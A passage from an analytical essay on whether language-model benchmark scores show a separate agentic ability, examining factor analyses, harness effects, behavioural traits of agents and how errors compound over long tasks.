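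A colleague of the author recognised that this component, which looks like an agentic factor, distinguishes Claude from other models. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest were all from OpenAI: GPT-5, o4-mini, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of GPT-4o. Epoch AI suggests that the component reflects Anthropic's focus on agentic coding, which did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

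This component shows only whether a model does better on these agentic tests than its general capability would suggest, so a high score doesn't mean that the model is a good agent. GPT-5 is at the same end as GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model, and at the opposite end from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though GPT-5's place on the index implies that it can complete much longer tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

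The negative weights for vision and mathematics are also less informative than they look. Because the first component has only positive weights, the second must have some negative weights to be uncorrelated with it. Some benchmarks would therefore have the opposite sign from the agentic tests even if training a model to act did not harm its mathematics.

SWE-bench Verified is not among the component's seven heaviest benchmarks, so its weight lies between −0.26 and 0.26. This counts against calling the component a general agentic ability, which should help with fixing bugs as well as with using a desktop. It also counts slightly against explaining the component by Anthropic's focus on coding.

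The way the analysis filled in missing scores may have exaggerated the Claude pattern. If a Claude model lacked an OSUniverse score, the analysis gave it the average of its nearest neighbours, which were probably other Claude models. This makes the family look more uniform than direct testing might show.

### One deep ability or many trained together

Epoch AI describes two imaginary worlds, either of which could explain the large first component. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise this one ability, and doing so improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and each needs its own work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for all the work.

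AlphaGo is a precedent for the contingent world, since it became superhuman at Go but could do nothing else. Early large language models fit the deep world better, because training them to predict the next word of ordinary web text was enough for them to beat systems that specialised in single language tasks.

Correlations between released models can't easily distinguish the two worlds, because both produce one large component. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world and as stronger evidence that developers spend heavily on specialised training data, including RL environments for particular industries. But that spending is still compatible with the deep world if training in one environment greatly improves performance in others.

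A better test would be to give models an unusual benchmark that they had not been trained for and see whether their scores followed general capability. But outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for it. Benchmarks also attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, so the well-known unusual ones may not be typical.

The answer affects what to expect from future agents. If abilities are contingent, agents can keep improving at many tasks, but developers will have to train for each improvement separately. If abilities instead stem from a deep general capability, improving that capability would also improve performance on agentic tasks without special training.

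### Why principal components can miss an agentic ability

Principal component analysis alone cannot identify an ability that differs from general capability but rises with it. Each component after the first must be uncorrelated with general capability, but agentic ability in the ordinary sense is almost certainly correlated with it, since stronger models are usually better agents.

Suppose that the ability to answer questions and the ability to act are separate, but correlate at 0.8. Three tests measure each one. Two tests of the same ability correlate at 0.9, so tests of different abilities correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If every test has a variance of 1, the first two components have these variances:

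first: 1 + 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.72 = 4.96 (83% of the total)

second: 1 + 2 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.72 = 0.64 (11% of the total)

The first component is an average of all six tests, and the second is the agentic tests minus the question tests. The ability to act contributes to both components, so neither is a measure of that ability alone.

Parallel analysis would make this problem worse. The usual version keeps a component only if its variance exceeds what unrelated tests would produce, which is about 1 in a very large table. The second component in the example has a variance of 0.64, so the method would find one factor no matter how many models took the tests, even though the two abilities share only 64% of their variance. With ten tests of each kind, the second component would have a variance of 1.9, well above the threshold. Parallel analysis can therefore miss an agentic factor entirely when a table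 has few agentic tests. Versions that analyze only the variance tests share are more sensitive.

This makes the borderline result in Epoch AI's data somewhat more impressive, because the first component already explained half of the variance, leaving less for the second than there would be in a random table. But filling gaps with the scores of similar models adds structure that random tables lack, unless they go through the same process.

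Two other kinds of model can represent an agentic ability that rises with general capability. A correlated-factors model gives each kind of test its own ability and estimates how closely the abilities correlate:

question score = a·q + error

agentic score = c·k + error

Here q is the ability to answer questions and k is agentic ability. If the model fits just as well with the correlation between q and k fixed at 1, there is no reason in the data to separate them. If the estimated correlation is clearly below 1, agentic ability is statistically distinct, even if it correlates strongly with q.

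The alternative, often called a bifactor model, has a general factor plus specific ones. Every test depends on general capability, and the agentic tests also share the b·s term introduced earlier. Researchers can then check whether agentic tests correlate more strongly with one another than general capability alone would predict. As in principal component analysis, s is uncorrelated with g, but researchers choose in advance which tests share s, so it doesn't have to be the contrast that explains the most remaining variance.

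A bifactor model needs at least three agentic tests to determine each test's weight on the agentic factor, s. With only two, the correlation that general capability doesn't explain gives the product of their weights, and many pairs of weights have the same product. For both kinds of statistical model, the tests should also cover different subjects and run in the same harness. PACE ran 14 language models in the same harness, but 14 is too few for a reliable fit.

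### One factor across 156 models

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* covers far more models. It applies principal axis factoring to scores that Artificial Analysis collected. Unlike principal component analysis, this method is designed to model only the variance that tests have in common. Parallel analysis favoured a single factor, which accounts for 75% of the variance.

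Two of the ten benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and the customer-service test τ-bench, are agentic. Each test's loading is its correlation with the factor, so one minus the squared loading is the share of the test's variance that the factor does not explain.

| Benchmark | Loading | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 0.943 | 11% |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.926 | 14% |
| SciCode | 0.922 | 15% |
| AA-LCR (long documents) | 0.875 | 23% |
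| AIME 2025 | 0.870 | 24% |
| IFBench | 0.861 | 26% |
| Terminal-Bench (agentic) | 0.834 | 30% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.825 | 32% |
| τ-bench (agentic) | 0.818 | 33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.768 | 41% |

The factor explains the agentic tests less well than most of the others, but two question tests, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, have similar or larger unexplained shares. Low loadings alone therefore don't distinguish agentic tests from the others. Noise also accounts for part of each unexplained share.

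The correlation between the two agentic tests would be more informative. If they share only general capability, it should be about 0.68, the product of their loadings on the general factor (0.834 × 0.818). A higher correlation, such as 0.85, would suggest that they also share something else. The study reports the loadings but not this correlation. Eight of the ten tests are made up of questions or self-contained problems, so the general factor mostly describes performance on those.

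The same study shows how much a one-factor result depends on the choice of tests. It gave ten models visual puzzles that involve completing a grid of shapes. Scores on these puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on 11 standard benchmarks. Ten models are too few to show that the two are unrelated, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68. But if the ten standard benchmarks had included several such puzzles, the factor might have explained less than 75% of the variance.

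### BenchPress and a different second factor

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, analysed many more agentic tests. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, 26 of which they class as agentic or tool-use tests, but 76.7% of the possible scores were missing. They concluded that two numbers for each model largely determine its scores on all the benchmarks.

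One of their arguments is that two components explain over 90% of the variance. This figure comes from small parts of the table with no missing scores. The largest part has 42 models but only four benchmarks, and the part with the most benchmarks, 13, has only six models. Two components explain 95.9% of the variance in the six-model part, but six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways, so two components would explain a large share even of random scores.

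For their other argument, which uses the whole table, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the known scores and predicted them with different numbers of factors. Two factors gave the most accurate predictions. This is a stronger test, because factors that merely fit noise make predictions worse. But a real third factor can also make predictions worse if there are too few scores to estimate it well. The result therefore shows that two factors are the most useful for prediction in a table with so many gaps, but there may be more than two underlying abilities.

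The first factor was again general capability. Across the scores that developers and testers actually reported, 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlated positively with it. The second factor differed sharply from the one in Epoch AI's data.

| | Epoch AI | Zeng and Papailiopoulos |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on the Claude side | Desktop use, office work, Factorio | Long documents, programming, code search |
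| Tests on the other side | Video, visual prediction, research mathematics | Web search by agents, finding software flaws, competition mathematics |
| Models on the Claude side | Five Claude models | Four Claude models and Llama 4 Maverick |
| Models on the other side | Five OpenAI models | Three small open-weight models, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-5.4 |

Claude models cluster at one end in both analyses, but the agentic tests don't consistently cluster with them. In Epoch AI's data, the agentic tests are at the same end as Claude and opposite mathematics, while in the larger table several of them are with mathematics and opposite Claude. If both analyses had found a general agentic ability, the agentic tests should have stayed together and kept roughly the same relation to other tests. The comparison supports differences between developers more than a single agentic factor.

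The age of the tests may explain some of the second factor in the larger table. Two of the five benchmarks at the end opposite Claude are mathematics competitions from 2026, and the other end includes older tests such as MBPP+, a set of short programming problems. The Claude models near the top of the factor all date from 2024 or 2025. Developers often report different benchmarks for new models than they did for old ones, so most of the scores that would link the two groups of tests are estimates.

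Zeng and Papailiopoulos used their findings to build BenchPress, which predicts missing benchmark scores. It converts percentages to logits, starts from the average, and adjusts for how strong the model is and how hard the benchmark is. It then adds a correction from two factors. When they hid half of each model's scores, the median error was 4.6 points.

That figure pools every kind of benchmark, and some agentic tests are much harder to predict. The researchers also looked for the best single predictor of each benchmark. For ComplexFuncBench, which tests complicated sequences of tool calls, the best predictor was the airline section of τ-bench, another agentic test. The median error was still 11.4 points, and the correlation of 0.85 was among the five weakest in the table. If both tests relied on a single agentic ability, the prediction should have been better, unless the scores are very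 noisy or come from very different harnesses.

Another experiment comes closer to testing for an agentic factor. For each of 43 benchmarks, Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed all the other benchmarks in its category and predicted its scores again. If agentic benchmarks shared something that other benchmarks lack, predictions for them should get worse without the other agentic benchmarks. Across all 43 benchmarks, the prediction errors did not change significantly.

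However, this result combines all the categories, so it could hide a loss of accuracy on agentic tests. In addition, SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench Hard are agentic tests but count as coding, so BenchPress could still get information about a model's agentic ability from them after the whole agentic category is removed.

In BenchPress, the best five benchmarks for predicting the rest of a model's scores include no agentic test, but the sixth choice, Terminal-Bench 2.0, is agentic. The five are GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro, a rating from the programming site Codeforces, and ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. With these five, the median error falls to 3.93 points, although the calculation counts the five known scores as predictions with no error.

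When benchmarks are chosen for how well they rank models, GPQA Diamond comes first and BrowseComp, which tests agents on web research, comes second. Adding BrowseComp to GPQA Diamond raises the share of model pairs in the right order from 78.9% to 82.5%. Adding MMLU-Pro instead raises it to 81.7%, so a second question-answering test is almost as useful as an agentic one.

### Four abilities instead of one

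A 2026 extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index does report a separate agentic axis. It uses item response theory, which estimates the abilities of models and the difficulty of tests together. Each model has four abilities (θ), and each benchmark has a positive weight (w) for each of them. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve, S, that begins at the score a model would get by guessing:

expected score = guess + (1 − guess) × S(w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃ + w₄θ₄ − difficulty)

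The four-axis model allows the four abilities to rise together, which avoids the main limitation of principal components. One axis corresponds to abstract puzzles, another to scientific knowledge and a third to older question benchmarks. The fourth corresponds to long agentic tasks, including SWE-bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index, a collection of freelance projects. The four-axis model predicts left-out scores much better than a one-axis model.

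Much of that improvement may be unrelated to agentic ability. The extension includes groups of humans as test-takers alongside the AI models. Most people find abstract puzzles easy and GPQA nearly impossible, while many language models show the opposite pattern, and a single axis cannot fit both. The four-axis model would therefore predict better even if AI models alone needed only one axis.

The data are also very sparse. Only 6% of the table is filled, and the average test-taker has about six scores from which to estimate four abilities. Repeated runs produced different sets of axes until the researchers added two assumptions: that more expert groups of humans are at least as good as less expert ones on every axis, and that new models tend to improve on their predecessors. Even then, four of the ten runs gave different estimates for 18 older or smaller models, though only on the agentic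 axis. The four axes are a plausible description of the scores, but they depend on the added assumptions as well as on the scores.

### How size and preparation shape the factors

A dominant first factor doesn't necessarily mean that models have only one important ability. Kearns warned that this factor can be a proxy for model size. The study used open-weight models' scores from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, on the parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. An ordinary factor analysis produced a dominant factor. Kearns then fitted a statistical model in which a language model's size influences several capabilities, and those capabilities, together with measurement error, determine its scores.

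The dominant factor disappeared. The new model fitted the data better for its complexity than ordinary factor analysis did, and it predicted results on unfamiliar tests better than the method of Ruan and colleagues. Separate abilities can therefore look like one because larger models have more of all of them, and size could hide an agentic ability in the same way.

The BIG-Bench Hard problems aren't agentic, though. The method would also be difficult to apply to today's leading models because it requires their sizes, which developers of proprietary models usually keep secret. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found parameter counts for only 25 of their 84 models.

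Differences in training can have the opposite effect and create factors that do not reflect a lasting difference in ability. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this with 61 open-weight models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks. Before each benchmark, they gave every model the same additional training on that benchmark's practice examples. They tried three training settings for each model and tested the version that did best on separate validation questions. This produced 1,464 trained models, one for each pairing of model and benchmark.

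Without this preparation, benchmarks often ranked models differently, even when they tested similar skills. On average, two benchmarks put 76% of model pairs in the same order. With the preparation, that rose to 88%, and agreement increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The two mathematics tests had agreed with each other no more than with some tests of other subjects, but after the preparation they agreed more closely than the tests in any other category.

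A single component then explained 86% of the variance in scores across all the models, and 93% within one model family. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smaller components in ordinary benchmark data may reflect how much each model had been trained for particular tasks. Models that predicted ordinary text better before the extra training also tended to score higher after it, which suggests that the remaining component was there before that training.

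The figure of 86% probably overstates how similar the models' abilities are. The models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so size alone would produce a strong first component. Models in the same family often differ mainly in size, which may be why the figure is even higher within families. The researchers also left out six benchmarks because of problems in the extra training, such as failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. This favours benchmarks on which the extra training works well.

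None of the 24 benchmarks is agentic, and practising multiple-choice questions differs from learning to act, so the result can't show that an agentic factor would disappear if every model had the same agentic training. But it does offer a simple explanation for the Claude component: Anthropic may have prepared its models more thoroughly for some kinds of task than OpenAI did. Zeng and Papailiopoulos likewise suggest that preparation may explain part of their second factor.

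An agentic factor that came from preparation would still matter to someone choosing a model, because they get the model as its developer trained it. Zhang and colleagues recommend ordinary testing for models that are ready to use, and giving models the same preparation before testing to judge what they could become. But a factor that came from preparation would be less stable than one that came from a lasting difference in how models work. It could shrink or show up in different tests as more developers train for the same tasks.

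## Do different agentic tasks measure the same ability?

If agentic ability is a single thing, a model with an unusual amount of it should have an advantage in coding, web research, office work and science. An advantage that appears only in coding is better described as skill at coding with tools.

The formula for a separate ability therefore needs another term:

score = a·g + b·s + c·d + error

The term d is skill in the task's own field. Scores on coding benchmarks can correlate closely because they all depend on the same d, even if s does not exist. Only correlation between fields, beyond what general capability (g) explains, is evidence of s. This is hard to check because agentic benchmarks cluster in a few fields. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compared 43 of them with the work people do in the United States and found that they concentrate heavily on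 computing and mathematics, which make up a small part of that work.

### Harbor's 54 benchmarks

In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) report the broadest comparison so far. They converted benchmarks into a common format so that any agent could attempt tasks that originally needed their own software. They ran eight proprietary models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks, in fields including software, mathematics, science, finance and medicine. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano; Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5; and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.

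Each model ran in Terminus-2, a harness that offers only a command line, and in its developer's own harness (Codex for OpenAI's models, Claude Code for Anthropic's and Gemini CLI for Google's). Each of the 16 model-harness pairs attempted every task three times.

When all eight models ran in Terminus-2, the first principal component explained 73.7% of the variance in their scores, measured in logits. If the scores were random, the first component would explain about 25%, so the benchmarks rank these models in similar ways. The second component explained 8.2%, which is unremarkable because the remaining 26.3% is spread over at most six components.

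With all 16 pairs, the first component's share of the variance fell to 67.1% and the second's rose to 10.1%. The second component separates the eight pairs that used Terminus-2 from the eight that used a developer's own harness, with no overlap. Every later component explains less than 6%. The largest pattern after overall strength therefore comes from the software around the model.

The dominant component also reflects general capability, which Shi and colleagues could not subtract because they had no independent measure of it. The component is therefore not necessarily agentic ability.

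Some of the 54 benchmarks also began as sets of questions, including GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, AIME, MMMLU (a multilingual version of MMLU) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). In Harbor, the model receives each question in a workspace where it can use tools, and typically writes its answer to a file. This setup can change the scores. Models did much better on Reasoning Gym, a set of generated puzzles, when they could write code than when they answered directly. But a model that already knows the answer to a GPQA question hardly needs to act.

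If agentic ability is separate, scores on these converted question sets should follow a different pattern from scores on the benchmarks that were agentic from the start. Shi and colleagues report components only for all 54 together, so their results don't show whether this happens. They have published every pair's scores, so others could check.

The sample is also small, and its 16 pairs share eight models, so they are not independent observations. A correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.89 with 16 independent systems, and from about zero to 0.94 with eight. The models also range from the very small GPT-5-nano to the leading models of early 2026, which inflates the first component. None of the eight is open-weight. Shi and colleagues did test five open-weight models, but only on Harbor-Index, a later selection of 82 hard tasks, where all five trailed the best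 proprietary models.

On individual tasks, the first component explains 32% of the variance. Shi and colleagues conclude that benchmark averages hide a richer structure. Some of that structure must be chance, because three attempts give only a rough estimate of how often a pair can complete a task. Averaging over many tasks removes most of this noise.

### Twelve benchmarks in place of 54

To find out how many benchmarks a tester needs, Shi and colleagues started with the one that correlated least with the others on average. At each step, they added the benchmark least similar to those already chosen, measured by its highest rank correlation with any of them. Once they had chosen twelve, each of the other 42 benchmarks correlated at 0.7 or more with at least one of the twelve.

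They also measured how predictable each benchmark was by hiding half of each pair's scores and predicting them with a method adapted from BenchPress. The typical error was 6.3 points, compared with 11.7 for guessing the benchmark's average.

| Benchmark, in order of choice | Subject | Strongest correlation with an earlier choice | Typical prediction error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodePDE | Code for solving differential equations | none | 16.4 |
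| LiveCodeBench | Competitive programming | 0.01 | 4.2–9.9 |
| IneqMath | Questions about inequalities | 0.11 | 9.9 |
| BFCL | Calling software functions | 0.27 | 2.9 |
| ResearchCodeBench | Code from machine-learning papers | 0.33 | 22.1 |
| FinanceAgent | Financial research | 0.47 | 20.2 |
| SLDBench | Finding laws in model-training results | 0.56 | 4.2–9.9 |
| StrongReject | Refusing harmful requests | 0.59 | 3.0 |
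| Reasoning Gym | Generated puzzles | 0.61 | 4.2 |
| CyberGym | Software security | 0.66 | 10.2 |
| LAB-Bench | Questions about biology figures | 0.67 | 16.8 |
| Omni-Math | Olympiad mathematics | 0.69 | 4.2–9.9 |

The twelve benchmarks are only a rough substitute for the full set, because two rankings that correlate at 0.7 share about half their variance. The procedure also favours noisy benchmarks, since noise lowers correlations. CodePDE, the starting point, has five tasks, and SLDBench has eight. LiveCodeBench came second only because it was unrelated to CodePDE, although it had one of the highest loadings on the general factor in the analysis of 156 models.

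Three of the twelve benchmarks, BFCL, StrongReject and Reasoning Gym, are also among the eight easiest to predict. This can happen when most models score about the same. The average on StrongReject is 92%, so a guess near the average is rarely far off, but small differences in score determine the ranking. A low rank correlation on such a test is therefore weak evidence of a distinct ability.

ResearchCodeBench and FinanceAgent are better candidates for measuring a separate agentic ability. Scores on both are hard to predict from other benchmarks, and each benchmark is internally consistent. A single component explains 78.4% of the variance between systems on ResearchCodeBench's tasks and 69.5% on FinanceAgent's, compared with 49.5% for the average benchmark. The systems therefore seem to differ in ways that the other benchmarks don't capture. But the rankings on these two benchmarks correlate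 at 0.47 at most, which suggests two specialised skills more than one agentic ability.

LAB-Bench may be hard to predict for other reasons. Its questions are about figures that the model has to open as image files, and Terminus-2 has no built-in tool for viewing images. GPT-5.4 sometimes gave up on difficult LAB-Bench questions, more often in Terminus-2 than in Codex. Gemini models sometimes dropped a correct answer after finding conflicting information online. A model's LAB-Bench score can therefore depend on its vision, its harness and how it handles conflicting search results, as well as its knowledge of biology.

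### How much carries over from one benchmark to another

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* separates what a model carries between benchmarks from what is peculiar to each one. It covers nine agentic benchmarks in areas such as web browsing, scientific programming, software repair and customer service. In its statistical model, a language model's ability on a benchmark, averaged over harnesses, has two parts:

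ability on this benchmark = shared part + part specific to this benchmark

The study projects that a fixed number of tasks would rank models by the shared part with a reliability of about 0.44 if all the tasks came from one benchmark, compared with 0.75 if they came from all nine.

These two figures give a rough size for the specific part. Reliability is the shared variance divided by the shared variance plus error. If the shared variance is 1, a reliability of 0.44 implies an error of 1.27, and 0.75 implies 0.33. Spreading the tasks over nine benchmarks cuts the specific part to a ninth and leaves the other errors unchanged, so:

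specific variance × 8/9 = 1.27 − 0.33

specific variance ≈ 1.06

Models therefore differ about as much in their advantages on particular benchmarks as in the ability that transfers between benchmarks. Some of these advantages also depend on the harness.

The benchmarks have less in common here than in Harbor's analysis, which used one harness for all its benchmarks and included some much weaker models. Both choices strengthen a common factor. Neither analysis removes the effect of general capability, so even the shared part may contain little that is specifically agentic. If the parts specific to each benchmark are this large, a model's unexpectedly good result on one agentic benchmark is a poor guide to its results on others.

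### The model's part and the harness's part

Because differences between harnesses can be mistaken for differences between models, several researchers have estimated both together. Shi and colleagues fitted each score, on a scale from 0 to 1, as the sum of the benchmark's typical score, a model effect, a harness effect and error. Model effects spanned 0.451, from GPT-5-nano to Gemini 3.1 Pro, while harness effects spanned 0.087, from Terminus-2 to Codex. Across eight science environments, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) also found that the model mattered most.

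However, most of the range in Harbor's model effects comes from the weakest models. The effects of the five strongest span only 0.106, so a buyer choosing among those five would gain almost as much from the best harness as from the best model. The harness estimates are also hard to interpret. Only OpenAI's models ran in Codex, only Anthropic's in Claude Code and only Google's in Gemini CLI, so the formula cannot separate how good a harness is from how well it suits its developer's models.

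Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, split ability with item response theory, using public results from four coding benchmarks:

P(success) = σ(θ_model + θ_harness − β_task)

The two θ terms are the abilities of the model and the harness, β is the task's difficulty, and σ converts the total from logits to a probability. For example, the harness Terminus-2 has an ability of −0.490, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 has 1.699, and GPT-5.2 has 2.697. On a GSO task of average difficulty (2.907), the formula gives Kimi K2.5 a 15% chance of success in Terminus-2 and GPT-5.2 a 33% chance. On a SWE-bench Verified task of average difficulty (−0.867), their chances are 89% and 96%. The same difference in ability therefore produces a gap of 18 percentage points on GSO and 7 on SWE-bench Verified.

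Splitting ability this way connects leaderboards that often share models or harnesses but rarely test the same model-harness pairs, and it allows predictions for new pairs. To test these predictions, Ge and colleagues hid all the results of some pairs whose model and harness each appeared elsewhere in the data. Their score was how often a randomly chosen success received a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is chance.

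| | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Using only each task's success rate | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Adding model and harness abilities | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Standard item response model fitted with the hidden results included | 0.949 | 0.935 |

The model abilities also correlated at 0.974 with those Ge and colleagues estimated from Terminus-2 runs alone. This is good evidence that the formula can remove most of the harness's effect from a model's score.

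This is weaker evidence that the two abilities add together. On SWE-bench Verified, a formula that used only the larger of the two abilities did almost as well as the sum (0.937 against 0.939). Also, 46 of the 72 harnesses appear only once, so the data can't separate the effect of each of those harnesses from the effect of the one model it ran.

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, tested whether the effects of model and harness simply add together by including a term for each model-harness pair, which would capture a harness that suits one model better than another. Across 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, the model accounted for 53% of the variance in ability, the harness for 38% and the pair for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models had run in only one harness. In the 35 runs where models and harnesses overlapped, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%, although the interval for the model's share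 runs from 54% to 93%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%.

The pair term improved the fit on both benchmarks, so ability is not exactly the sum of a model part and a harness part. The departure is small, but it can still matter for a particular model. In an agent from the company EPAM, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 53% of the tasks, its best result, while GPT-4o solved only 26%, compared with 38% to 39% in two other harnesses. On SWE-bench Verified, Bulut's formula had an average error of 7.4 percentage points when predicting success rates for model-harness pairs it had not been fitted to. This was no better than using the average of the same model's other runs, which had an error of 7.2 points.

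*Agent Evaluation Reliability* found that benchmarks ranked models less reliably than fixed model-harness pairs. Reliabilities ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 for models and from 0.935 to 0.994 for pairs. Most of the paper's nine main benchmarks have results from only two harnesses, and adding more tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. A model's score can also vary widely between harnesses. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o scored 66.7% on part of τ-bench in one harness and 40.0% in another, although the difference was only four tasks out of 15.

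These model abilities combine general capability, knowledge of programming and any separate skill at acting, so none of them isolates agentic ability. Ge and colleagues and Bulut used only coding and command-line benchmarks, so their estimates can't show that a skill carries over to office work or web research.

### Habits of acting

Agentic ability might also show in how models go about a task. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) looked for consistent habits in records of agents' runs. They collected 345,667 runs and analysed a sample of 27,803, which covers 80 models, 50 harnesses and 12 types of task.

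The researchers used a language model to label each step of a run with actions such as planning, reasoning or executing. They turned the labels into 211 measures, such as how often the tested model plans and what it does afterwards, and added 107 measures of its wording. After subtracting the average effects of task type and harness, they kept only the 79 measures that agreed between random halves of a model's runs, carried over between types of task and differed between models.

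Factor analysis reduced these to six traits. Two describe actions:

- **Planful:** the model states what it will do next at almost every step.
- **Deliberate:** the model spends much of each step analysing what it has just observed.

The other four (talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist) describe wording. A model is "responsible", for example, if it writes as though working alongside the reader, with words like "we" and "please".

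Both action traits reappeared each time the researchers repeated the whole analysis with one type of task left out, with an average similarity of 0.99 out of 1. Part of this stability comes from the method, since the researchers had already discarded measures that varied too much between tasks, and any two of the repeated analyses share most of their data.

The labels are less reliable. On the 56 steps labelled by both the language model and a human, agreement beyond chance was 0.30, where 1 is perfect, and only 0.22 for planning. The model labelled 22 of these steps as containing planning, and the human labelled 11. Averaging over thousands of runs would remove most of the random error, but it would not correct a tendency to mistake certain phrasing for planning.

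Planfulness had a correlation of 0.38 with success, while deliberation had almost none (0.06). Zhao, Gao and colleagues conclude that planfulness directly helps models succeed. But newer models are generally more capable, and they also tend to be more planful (planfulness and release date had a correlation of 0.42). If success and release date had a correlation of, say, 0.5, the correlation between planfulness and success among models of the same age would fall to about 0.22. The researchers did not control for general capability, which might explain the remaining link.

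Open-weight models are more planful on average than proprietary ones. In the published scores, 38 open-weight models average about 0.4 standard deviations above the mean, and 40 proprietary models average about 0.4 below it. OpenAI's models, most of which score low, account for part of this gap of about 0.8, but it is still about 0.5 without them. Open-weight models also score about 0.6 standard deviations higher on deliberation, although three Llama models contribute much of that difference.

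These traits describe how a model tends to act, whereas an ability concerns what it can achieve. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a small open-weight model, has a planfulness score of 1.57, close to Claude Sonnet 4.6's 1.98 and well above GPT-5.2's −1.62, but that doesn't make it a better agent than GPT-5.2. A model can announce a poor plan at every step, and a capable one can carry out a long series of correct commands without comment.

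Some planning may also be missing from the records, because developers can hide a model's reasoning. OpenAI's two open-weight models also score low (−1.28 and −1.71), even though users can read their reasoning, so hidden reasoning probably does not fully explain the company's low scores.

Researchers could test whether a tendency to plan contributes to agentic ability by instructing the same model to plan more or less often, keeping the harness and tasks the same, and comparing its success rates. If more planning helped in coding, web research and office work alike, the tendency to plan would be a plausible component of a general agentic ability.

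## Could long tasks simply magnify differences in ordinary skill?

Agentic tasks take many steps, so small differences in reliability per step can become large differences in success rate. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time, another gets it right 98% of the time, and a single wrong step fails the task.

| Steps in the task | Success at 99% per step | Success at 98% per step | Gap in points | Gap in logits |
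|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% | 1 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 95% | 90% | 5 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 61% | 36% | 24 | 0.98 |
| 200 | 13% | 2% | 12 | 2.16 |

The simplest alternative to a separate agentic ability is that long tasks magnify small differences in ordinary skill. Two models can perform almost equally well on a single question, yet one can succeed far more often on a 50-step task, even though neither has any special ability to act.

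If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of getting n steps right in a row is pⁿ. To find the length it completes half the time, set pⁿ equal to 0.5 and take logarithms:

n × ln(p) = ln(0.5), so n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If steps succeed independently, a model that gets 99% of them right has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps, while a model that gets 98% right has the same chance at about 34. When accuracy is close to 100%, this length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy adds less than a point to the score on a single-step test but makes the length ten times greater. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues on this basis that short tests understate progress.

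They illustrated this with a simple task. A model receives a dictionary that gives each word a number, then a list of words whose numbers it must look up and add. GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words in one go with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would make about one error in 9,800 steps and Gemini 2.5 Pro about one in 540, so a test of a few hundred single steps could not reliably distinguish them.

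Even if there is no separate agentic ability, fitting a straight line from question scores to agentic scores, in percentages or in logits, can leave a residual that comes from task length alone. This is because success rates compound over longer tasks, so even the gap in logits grows with length, as the last column of the table shows. Under this simple model, the gap stays the same at every length only if success rates are converted to ln(−ln(success rate)).

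However, if short and long tasks consist of the same kinds of step, the more reliable model stays ahead at every length. GPT-5-mini fell behind weaker diagnosticians in Long and colleagues' medical cases because the task included a new kind of step, asking for facts. Compounding might have enlarged that difference but could not have reversed the order by itself.

The formula assumes that a model's accuracy is the same at every step, whatever has happened before, and that the model never recovers from an error.

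### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's time horizons, measuring task length in the minutes a person would need instead of in steps. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next minute, given no failure so far. If it is constant, the chance of success declines exponentially with task length, and the 50% time horizon is a half-life. Doubling a task's length then squares the chance of success.

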